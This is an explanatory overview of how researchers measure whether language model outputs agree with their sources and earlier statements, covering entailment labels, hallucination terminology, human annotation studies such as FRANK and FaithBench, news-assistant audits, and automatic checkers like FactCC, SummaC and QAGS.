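# Measuring whether language models' statements agree with their inputs and earlier outputs

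## What is compared: sources, earlier statements and latent beliefs

People expect a language model's summary to match the source document, and its answers to the same question to be compatible from one day to the next. Studies of *explicit consistency*, which some papers call external consistency, test whether what an output states agrees with other written text, such as the input, an earlier output or another answer. Fewer studies test whether something unwritten stays stable, such as a belief or a private choice that might explain what the model writes.

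In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some authors define the term to fit their own study, some define it very broadly, and some leave it undefined. The definitions often cover quite different aspects of a model's behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. Consistency scores from two papers may therefore measure unrelated things, so a reader needs to know which texts the researchers compared in order to interpret a score.

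### One leaflet, three verdicts

Suppose a user pastes in a one-line leaflet, "The clinic opened in 2019 and has 40 beds," and asks for a description of the clinic. The model replies that the clinic opened in 2015, has 40 beds and employs a dentist. The leaflet is the *source*, the input text that the output should be based on. The reply contains three *claims*, statements that a reader can check one at a time. The claim about beds is *supported* because the source implies it. The claim about the opening year is *contradicted* because the source rules it out. The claim about a dentist is *unsupported* because the source neither implies it nor rules it out.

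A single verdict on the whole sentence would have to be "contradicted", and the tally would omit the correct claim about the number of beds. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, warn that splitting should preserve hedges. "The clinic probably employs a dentist" and "the clinic employs a dentist" are different claims, and a procedure that drops the "probably" checks something the model never wrote.

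A few turns later, the user asks whether the clinic could join a regional emergency plan, and the model answers that the clinic's 60 beds should be enough. That figure contradicts both the leaflet and the model's first reply.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

The three verdicts come from natural language inference, a task in which a person or a program decides how a hypothesis relates to a premise. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) gives the usual definitions. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradictory one must be false, and a neutral one could be either. When the premise is a source and the hypothesis is a claim, these labels become supported, contradicted and unsupported.

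Strict logic is often too narrow for comparing statements. "The clinic has 60 beds" and "the clinic has 40 beds" are logically compatible, because a building with 60 beds also has 40, but ordinary readers take "has 40 beds" to give the total. Under the standard definition, which *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) takes from Dagan and colleagues, a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Entailment* therefore means that a sensible reader with everyday background knowledge who accepts the first text must also accept the second.

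Whether two texts contradict each other depends on what they are about. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) discuss two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict if they describe the same sinking; otherwise they are unrelated. If labellers never assume a shared event, they will find contradictions only where a sentence makes a sweeping general statement. If they always assume one, they must mark a sentence about the appointment of a Supreme Court justice and a sentence about somebody's lunch as contradictory. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by tying every pair to one photograph. Workers read a caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the clinic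 example, 40 and 60 beds conflict only if both figures refer to the same building at the same date. Anyone reading the conversation would assume they do, but the two sentences alone don't establish it.

People disagree about the labels even when the photograph is fixed. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels each for about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected five new labels for each of 225 pairs from the same collection, all originally labelled neutral. All five annotators agreed on 105 of them. When the annotators disagreed, they still rated their confidence at well over four on a six-point scale, so much of the disagreement seems to come from firmly held rival readings rather than guessing. These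 pairs come from the most contested category, so a random sample would presumably show more agreement.

Part of the problem is that "neutral" covers two situations, as *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) points out. An annotator may find no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, as with the dentist, or strong reasons for both. If the leaflet gave 40 beds on the front and 60 on the back, the claim "40 beds" would be labelled neutral, as the dentist claim was, although the source contradicts itself about the beds and lacks the relevant information about the dentist.

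Human labelling is slow, so most studies use a *checker*, an automatic method that scores whether a text supports or contradicts a claim. A *judge* is a checker that prompts a general language model for the verdict.

### Three comparisons between written texts

The most familiar comparison is between an output and its input. A claim that contradicts the input always counts as a failure, but the task determines whether an unsupported claim does, and also what the source is. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, point out that the source is a document in summarisation, a table or other non-linguistic data in data-to-text writing, and the dialogue history or some background sentences in conversation. Researchers tolerate very little added material in summaries but more in open-ended chat, where a system also has to be engaging. Zhang, Li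 and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a passage about a friend called Hill and gets one about Lucas. They also count departures from the user's instructions as conflicts with the input, so they compare the output with what the user wanted as well as with what the source contains.

Researchers can also compare an output with what the model wrote earlier in the same conversation. A *self-contradiction* occurs when two of the model's statements cannot both be true and no new information justifies the change. For example, the model contradicts itself if it says there are 40 beds and later says there are 60. If the user mentions in between that a new wing has added 20 beds, however, the model should change its answer to 60. Later statements can also make claims that the earlier ones don't support, since a conversation could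 not progress otherwise. A self-contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. If the model had first said 60 beds and then 40, its later reply would contradict the earlier one but match the leaflet. A single reply can also contradict itself. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a paragraph about the basketball commissioner Adam Silver switches halfway through to describing his predecessor, Stern.

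The remaining comparison is between outputs from separate conversations, each with no record of the others. Novikova and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Researchers may repeat an identical input, or they may vary it in ways that should leave the answer unchanged, such as by paraphrasing. They can also ask logically related questions. A model that answers yes to "Does the clinic have more than 50 beds?" should answer no to "Does it have 50 or fewer?" The clearest failure is a set of answers that cannot all be true. Some studies are stricter and count any difference in meaning, so "40 beds" and "a few dozen beds" would be inconsistent. Answers can also differ by chance, because most systems draw each fragment of text at random from a range of likely candidates. Novikova and colleagues caution that a high temperature, which makes unlikely candidates more frequent, may artificially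 inflate inconsistency by producing words the model would rarely produce otherwise.

### Agreement and truth

None of this establishes when the clinic opened. Suppose the leaflet has a misprint and the true year is 2018. The leaflet then supports the claim that the clinic opened in 2019, but the claim is false. A model that wrote 2018 because the correct date appeared in its training data would be correct but would contradict the leaflet. Similarly, if the clinic does employ a dentist, the claim that it does is true even though the leaflet does not support it.

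Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a prompt with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They count this as an error against the input, although the games did take place in Paris. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found a system that added the year 2016 to a summary of an article on a London mayoral election. The year was right but did not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues are willing to accept such additions when they are correct, because human summarisers draw on background knowledge too, but over 90% of the outside material in the summaries they studied was wrong.

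Liu and colleagues argue that every verdict of this kind assumes a reference and a rule for settling conflicts between references. For example, a passage in the prompt may give Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, while the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. That reply is an error if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world.

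A checker that has only the leaflet cannot detect the misprint, and a fact-checker that has only an official register of clinics cannot tell whether a summary departed from the leaflet. Comparing outputs with each other is also limited. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false, but two answers that agree may both be false. For example, a model that gives 60 beds in a hundred separate runs is consistent but wrong about the clinic.

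### Overlapping vocabulary

*Faithfulness*, *groundedness* and *factual consistency* usually all mean agreement with the source. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent and truthful to the source, and treat it as the opposite of hallucination. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) calls the source facts "grounding data" and an output grounded if those data support it. *Factual consistency* is the most misleading of the three terms, since the facts are normally those in the document. *Factuality* more often means agreement with the world, but Ji and colleagues note that some authors take the source as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. Novikova and colleagues describe an unrelated use of *faithfulness* in work on explanations, where a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

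The meaning of *hallucination* has changed the most. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation, where it meant content the document did not support, to its present loose use for any fluent falsehood. Surveys have tried to clarify the term by dividing it into types. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) separates factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. Zhang and colleagues use three categories, for conflicts with the input, with the model's own earlier text and with established fact. Researchers also disagree about whether the dentist claim is a hallucination. It is one under the definition in Maynez and colleagues, which covers any unsupported span, but Liu and colleagues reserve the word for claims that the chosen reference makes false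 and would mark this one "unknown".

The terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* need the most caution because papers define them differently. Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material comes from. An intrinsic error misuses information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information from outside it. Ji and colleagues call a claim intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Bang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Ji survey, use intrinsic for any inconsistency with the input, including unsupported claims, and extrinsic for inconsistency with the training data. Here is how the three schemes would label claims about the clinic, including a new claim that it opened *with* 40 beds. That claim uses only the leaflet's own words, but the leaflet doesn't support it because it gives only the present number of beds.

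| Claim | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 2015 | extrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| It opened with 40 beds | intrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic, possibly also extrinsic |
| It employs a dentist | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic, possibly also extrinsic |

Both the older and newer senses are still in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the division into contradicted and unverifiable content, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the scheme from *HalluLens* in its experiments. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" measured under the two senses are not comparable.

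Some papers use *self-consistency* to mean a property that can be measured, but it is also the name of a technique for producing answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through the same problem many times, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per problem, this majority vote raised one large model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. If three runs answer 40, 40 and 60 beds, the technique returns 40 and does not report the disagreement that a consistency study would record.

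### Latent beliefs

A player in a guessing game silently picks an otter and answers that it has fur, that it swims and that it is not bigger than a horse. Halfway through, she switches to a beaver. Her earlier answers fit a beaver just as well, so comparing her answers with one another would not reveal the switch. A language model's counterpart to the chosen animal is a *latent belief*, an unwritten state that researchers infer from the model's answers, actions or activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and take to explain what it says. *Latent consistency* is the stability or coherence of that state. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran guessing games of this kind with models, calls it implicit consistency. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) uses "latent consistency"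 more narrowly, for agreement among signals from a model's internal layers.

Researchers can observe such a state only indirectly. They can put a *probe question* to a copy of the conversation, which elicits the model's current choice or belief and leaves the original untouched. They can also use an *activation probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a quantity that any one output may reflect only noisily, so they estimate it from many outputs. A state of the expected kind may also not exist. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model playing the guessing game does not commit to an object and instead composes each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user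 regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits every answer equally well.

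## Human readers checking outputs against their sources

The most direct way to check whether an output agrees with its source is to have people read both. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, call human evaluation the gold standard for this purpose, although it is slow, expensive and partly subjective. Researchers also score automatic checkers by how well they reproduce human verdicts, so mistakes in the human labels distort those scores.

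### How an annotation study works

Suppose researchers want to know how often a model misdescribes clinics. They draw 200 clinic leaflets at random and have the model describe each clinic from its leaflet. Trained readers, called annotators, then check each description against its leaflet. The resulting error rate applies to that model and to leaflets like those in the sample. If the researchers had picked only leaflets that had caused errors before, the rate would apply only to leaflets of that kind.

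Annotators can mark the faulty words, judge each sentence or claim, or give one verdict on the whole output. Smaller units show where an error is but take more work to check. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* (2026), two annotators checked 20 runs of AI systems that search the web and write reports. The runs contained about 8,800 actions and claims, and each pass through them took 25 to 50 hours.

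Annotators may choose between yes and no, among three verdicts (supported, contradicted and unsupported), or from a longer list of error types. They usually label a practice batch first, which exposes gaps in the instructions. Several people then label each output independently, and the researchers combine their labels by a rule such as majority vote. More outputs count as faulty under a rule that requires only one objection than under a rule that requires every annotator to object.

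### Agreement between annotators

Two annotators with the same instructions may still disagree, in which case the label depends on the reader as well as the text. Annotators who both use the same label most of the time will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed share of matching labels and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

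In this invented example, Ana and Ben have each labelled the same 100 claims about clinics.

| | Ben: supported | Ben: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Ana: not supported | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two readers agreed on 72 + 12 = 84 of the 100 claims, so *p*, the observed agreement, is 0.84. Each reader chose "supported" for 80% of the claims. If they had chosen labels at that rate without reading, we would expect both to pick "supported" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the claims and "not supported" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *c*, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. If they had used the two labels equally often and still agreed on 84 claims, *c* would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare if errors are much more common in one of them.

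Studies with more than two annotators per item mostly report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance. Some researchers let annotators discuss their disagreements before settling the final labels. Agreement between independent readers has to be measured before that discussion. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* reports a kappa of 0.83 before its two annotators conferred and full agreement afterwards.

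Annotators can also be confident and wrong. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts checked claims from AI-written research reports, which meant comparing long documents. Working alone, they got only 60.8% of a test set right, despite rating their confidence highly. They did better when they reviewed an AI system's verdicts and reasons, but their labels were then no longer independent of such systems.

### Errors in news summaries, 2020 and 2021

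Later work followed the approach of two studies of news summaries. These studies tested systems older than today's chat models, so their error rates are only of historical interest.

Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 BBC articles from XSum, a collection that uses each article's introductory sentence as its reference summary. For each article, they took that sentence and one-sentence summaries from four systems, for a total of 2,500 summaries. Three annotators read each summary, marked any words the article did not support, and labelled them intrinsic (misusing information from the article) or extrinsic (adding information from outside it). Agreement on these word-level labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73.

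A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries were hallucinated, with extrinsic errors in 63% to 72% and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%. The rate for the journalists' own sentences was similar, at 77%, but only 7% of them contained an intrinsic error. An introductory sentence often gives facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and systems trained on such sentences presumably learned to add facts too. The journalists' additions, however, were presumably true. Of the best system's summaries, 27% stayed within the article and another 8% went beyond it but were true.

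*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divided errors more finely. The researchers took 250 articles from XSum and 250 from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories with summaries of about three sentences. Four systems summarised each XSum article and five summarised each CNN/DM article, producing 2,250 summaries with 4,942 sentences. Three crowd workers judged each sentence and chose a type for any error they found. The workers had to pass a test first, and the researchers planted artificial errors to check their attention.

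The examples in this table are adapted from the paper. They concern an article that says the FDA, the American medicines regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | what happened | The FDA rejected the vaccine |
| Entity | who or what was involved | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | time, place or manner | The approval came in 2014 |
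| Coreference | a pronoun has the wrong referent or none | "They" appears, but nobody has been mentioned |
| Discourse link | order or cause | Trials came before DNA sequencing, not after |
| Out of article | the article lacks the information | China has begun trials |
| Grammar | the sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one error in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DM summaries. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/DM. The overall rates are more reliable than this breakdown because workers agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.58) than on the type of error (0.39), even though the second figure covers only sentences that all three workers considered wrong.

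### Attribution to identified sources

An output can be too unclear to compare with any source. For example, a reader can't tell what "He was 25 years old" claims without knowing who "he" is and what time is meant. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that addresses this problem, called Attributable to Identified Sources. To meet it, the system must supply a source passage with its statement, and a typical hearer must be willing to affirm "According to this passage, [statement]."

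Annotators apply the standard in two stages. They first see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether they understand everything in the output. If the conversation concerns George Harrison's first solo album, for instance, the sentence above means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial, because readers otherwise use it to interpret unclear sentences. Annotators then see the source and say whether it supports everything in the output. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date would support the example, since a reader can work out his age.

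Under this strict standard, an output fails if any part of it is misleadingly worded, lacks context or changes even a small detail. A failure may therefore mean that the source contradicts the output or only that it doesn't fully support it. The annotators judged whole summaries because individually faithful sentences can mislead when a system puts them in the wrong order. Rashkin and colleagues leave it to other methods to check whether the source is true.

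They tested the standard on 200 outputs from each of several systems, with five annotators per output and a majority vote. Among the outputs that annotators found clear, question-answering systems given the source document passed 87% to 88% of the time. Versions of the same systems without the document passed 22% to 25% of the time, so the labels reflect whether a system used its source. The pass rate has to be read alongside the share of outputs that were clear. One small model without task-specific training passed 83% of the time, but only 43% of its answers were clear enough to judge, so about 36% passed both stages.

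The agreement figures show why a correction for chance matters. On one set of conversations, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on clarity 93% of the time and on support 88% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.60 for clarity and 0.79 for support. Nearly all of those outputs were clear, so annotators would often have agreed on clarity by chance. Rashkin and colleagues also had two members of their team label a small sample as experts. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the experts, who were stricter. In question answering, most disagreements about support arose because the answer and the passage named someone differently, for example by full name in one and surname in the other. Annotators tended to accept such answers, while the experts tended to reject them. Annotators and experts agreed on whether news summaries were clear no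 more than chance would predict.

All three studies included the pointer-generator network, a summariser from 2017 that can copy words from the article. Its error rate ranged from 2% to more than 96%.

| Study | Articles | What made a summary faulty | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum | all three annotators marked the same word | 75% |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | XSum | a majority found an error in any sentence | over 96% |
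| Pagnoni and colleagues | CNN/DM | a majority found an error in any sentence | 26% |
| Rashkin and colleagues | CNN/DM | a majority found the summary clear but not fully supported | 2% of clear summaries |

Much of the difference between the collections comes from the task. The version trained on CNN/DM mostly copied sentences, while the one trained on XSum had to write its own. Within each collection, the counting rule probably explains much of the gap. Pagnoni and colleagues required only a majority and counted unclear pronouns and garbled grammar as errors, whereas Rashkin and colleagues excluded the 10% of summaries that annotators found unclear before calculating the rate. The samples and annotators also differed, so the effect of the rule can't be isolated from the table.

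### FaithBench and the problem of hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* to get human labels for newer models without spending annotators' time on obvious errors that automatic checkers already catch. They started with summaries from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, which makes checkers and employed many of the researchers. Ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had each summarised the same passages. Some passages were meant to mislead the models, such as a text that mixed facts about two people in the same profession.

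Bao and colleagues ran five checkers on the summaries and called a summary challenging if the checkers disagreed about it. They kept a passage only if at least seven of its ten summaries were challenging. After they removed passages that contradicted themselves or contained stray captions and advertisements, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect spans and explained their reasons. Two or three of them labelled each batch. Besides "consistent" for a clean summary and "unwanted" for a clear and unwelcome error, they had two labels for borderline cases:

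- **Questionable** applies when reasonable readers could differ over whether the span is a hallucination at all.
- **Benign** applies when the span clearly goes beyond the passage, but general knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. If a passage described a clinic in Paris, a summary that added "in France" would be benign.

Each annotator's verdict on a summary was the worst label they gave to any span in it. For summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted, alpha was 0.75. It fell to 0.58 when questionable became a third category and benign summaries counted as consistent. Both figures were calculated after a round of discussion, before which alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues take the low agreement on borderline cases as a reason for the extra labels, but it also means that the labels for those cases are unreliable.

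The extra labels change how the models rank. GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with unwanted content, at 39%, and Command-R had the most, at 74%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth on that measure with 49%, but dropped to joint seventh with 84% when questionable and benign spans were also counted, because it often added benign material. The choice of model therefore depends on whether a reader welcomes correct background that isn't in the source.

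None of these percentages measures how often the models err in ordinary use. Suppose a model writes 10,000 summaries. The checkers agree on 9,000, of which 2% contain an error, and disagree on 1,000, of which 50% contain an error. The overall error rate is 6.8%, but a sample drawn only from the disputed summaries gives 50%. To estimate the overall rate, one would also need labels for the undisputed summaries, but Bao and colleagues set aside the passages those summaries came from. They warn that their error rates and rankings may not hold for summaries in general.

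Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which checkers disagreed. This also lowers the checkers' scores, because at least one checker must be wrong about each summary. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a checker flags and the share of clean ones that it passes, counting questionable summaries as faulty. Guessing gives 50%. The checkers scored between 45% and 58%, and the best was GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. None of them could be relied on to settle the disputed cases, but these scores do not show how they perform on typical ones.

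### Audits of systems in public use

Audits of deployed products usually count several kinds of fault, only some of which are disagreements with a source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study involving 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put a shared set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The organisers chose questions that many broadcasters had covered and did not try to trick the assistants. 271 journalists reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and the results include 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

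The main finding was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, meaning a fault serious enough to matter to a reader. That figure combines quite different kinds of fault.

| What the journalists assessed | Answers with a significant issue | Is it a disagreement with a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% | Partly, since answers without sources also count |
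| Whether direct quotations match their source | 12% of answers with quotations | Yes |
| Whether the facts are right | 17% | Only if the cited source has them right |
| Whether the answer gives enough context | 14% | No |
| Whether opinion is distinct from fact | 6% | Not necessarily |

The journalists also checked whether answers wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. Even the 31% figure for sourcing does not measure how often claims were contradicted or unsupported. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, and 42% gave no direct link to any source. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure falls to about 18%.

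Separating the questions is useful because an answer can pass one and fail another. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The error came from relying on an article almost 20 years old. Gemini's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT contradicted its own source. It described American tariffs as applying to goods related to fentanyl, but the White House page it cited described them as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

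The report gives no agreement statistic. Project teams reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't find errors the journalists missed. The broadcasters also have a stake in how assistants treat their work, although hiding the assistants' names kept them from favouring one assistant over another. At the BBC, which had run an earlier round, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Some of that fall may be due to easier questions. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

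Omissions are the most common errors made by AI scribes, which turn recorded medical consultations into clinical notes. *One note in three* (2026) reviews several audits of these products. In one of them, Biro and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes, and reviewers sorted the 127 errors they found into four classes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Checking each claim in a note against the recording would miss these errors, because a note that leaves out a patient's chest pain may still consist entirely of supported claims. The percentages are shares of the errors found, so they don't show how many notes contain an error. Across the audits that *One note in three* compares, omissions range from 54% to 86% of errors. None of those audits reports how much its reviewers' own standards affected the count,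 so some of this variation may come from the reviewers rather than the products.

Human readers can establish that an answer is wrong, but they usually have to guess why. In late May 2025, several assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. An assistant could make that mistake because its training data were old, because it found an old web page, or because it misread a current one. The EBU found cases of both outdated and misread sources. Gemini also repeatedly credited broadcasters it hadn't cited, and the EBU could only suggest that this was because it had been asked to use their reporting. A wrong answer also doesn't show what the model treats as true. For example, one of Copilot's answers named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

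## How automatic checkers decide whether a source supports a claim

Human readers are too slow to rank many models or check every answer a product gives, so automatic checkers do these tasks. Most checkers produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, and researchers choose a threshold above which a text counts as supported. Checkers differ mainly in how much text they compare at once and how they combine the results.

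### Why counting shared words fails

The oldest automatic scores measure word overlap. ROUGE, designed for summaries, and BLEU, designed for machine translation, reward an output for sharing word sequences with a reference text, such as a summary that a person wrote. If the reference is "The clinic opened in 2019 and has 40 beds," ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, such as "clinic," and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, such as "40 beds."

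| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2019 and has 60 beds | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The clinic, which has forty beds, dates from 2019 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The first output gives the wrong number of beds and the second is entirely correct, yet the first scores higher on both measures. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that such scores weight all words equally, although a number or a "not" can carry most of a sentence's meaning.

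Later similarity scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase can score well. They still measure how similar two texts are, not whether they agree. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) tested six systems that explain why a shopper might like a product, comparing each explanation with one drawn from the shopper's own review. BERTScores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but a judge found support for only 4% to 33% of the systems' statements on average. Some of the similarity probably comes from stock phrasing, because Kabongo and Guigue built the reference explanations from a template.

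### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker estimates whether the source implies the output. To train one, researchers need many examples with known verdicts. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had no such collection, and crowd workers' labels proved too unreliable. They therefore manufactured examples for their checker, FactCC, from news articles:

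1. They picked a random sentence from an article. Left as it was, the sentence counted as consistent with the article.
2. They made further consistent versions by translating the sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning.
3. They made inconsistent versions by rule. The rules added or removed a "not", swapped a pronoun, or replaced a name or number with another from the same article.
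4. They randomly repeated or deleted words, so that the checker would learn to tolerate clumsy text.

This produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues used them to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to take a whole article and one summary sentence as input and classify the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article. A second version also highlights the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the summary.

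Artificial errors are easy to produce, but they don't closely resemble real ones. One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The number rule doesn't distinguish dates from quantities, so it could turn the leaflet's sentence into a claim that the clinic has 2019 beds. Most of the errors that FactCC missed were violations of common sense, which people spot easily but rules can't easily produce. Each training example also began as a single sentence from the article, so the training data included few claims that combine several sentences.

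Another approach reused models already trained on general entailment data, but early attempts did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) explained that entailment datasets mostly pair single sentences, so the models did poorly on whole documents. One model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. When the same model compared that sentence with each document sentence separately, its highest score was 0.04.

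SummaC therefore scores each source sentence paired with each summary sentence. In this invented example, the rows are three source sentences and the columns are two summary sentences.

| | The clinic has been open since 2019 | The maternity ward opened in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2019 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Its maternity ward opened two years later | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| The clinic has 40 beds | 0.05 | 0.08 |
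| **Highest score** | **0.92** | **0.31** |

The simplest version, called zero-shot because it needs no further training, takes the highest score in each column and averages them, giving (0.92 + 0.31) / 2 = 0.615. The maximum makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough, and the rest of the source may be about something else.

However, the source fully supports the claim about the maternity ward, since a reader can add the two years in one sentence to the 2019 in the other and get 2021. The checker compares the claim with each sentence separately, and neither supports it alone, so the claim gets a low score. If the checker had used both sentences as one premise and given the claim 0.90, the summary would have scored 0.91. Laban and colleagues also tried dividing the source into blocks of two sentences, which would work here because the relevant sentences come first and second. It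 would not help if they came second and third, since the blocks don't overlap.

Averaging sentence scores can hide a single error. If nine sentences in a summary score 0.95 and a tenth, which is false, scores 0.02, the average is still about 0.86. A user who wants to find single errors has to look at the score for each sentence.

A second version of SummaC relies less on the maximum score, which a single outlier can distort. It sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into bins and learns to convert the counts into a single number. With five equal bins, the sentence about 2019 would have counts of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the sentence about the maternity ward would have counts of 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and trained this step on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. The trained version did better on their tests, but its scores are harder to trace to a particular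 source sentence.

Both versions normally use only the probability of entailment, so a low score doesn't show whether the source contradicts the claim or lacks the information. Laban and colleagues found that also using the probability of contradiction made little difference to overall accuracy, but the distinction may matter to a user. One of Kabongo and Guigue's scores subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of entailment. If "60 beds" has an entailment probability of 0.05 and a contradiction probability of 0.90, it scores −0.85, while "employs a dentist", with 0.05 for both, scores 0.

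### Question-answering checkers

If a summary agrees with its source, questions about the summary should have the same answers in both texts. Wang and colleagues built a checker called QAGS on this idea. It picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model writes questions that have those phrases as answers. Another model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. QAGS then scores each pair of answers by the words they share and averages the scores over 20 questions.

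Suppose the source is the original one-line leaflet, and the output says that the clinic opened in 2015, has 40 beds and employs a dentist. With three questions, the result might be:

| Question | Answer from the leaflet | Answer from the output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the clinic open? | 2019 | 2015 | 0 |
| How many beds does the clinic have? | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Who works at the clinic? | none | a dentist | 0 |

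The overall score is 1/3. The answers also show what is wrong with the output: the leaflet gives a different date and doesn't mention staff. The questions come from the output, so they can't reveal what it leaves out. Some other checkers write questions from the source too, which also tests how much of the source the output covers.

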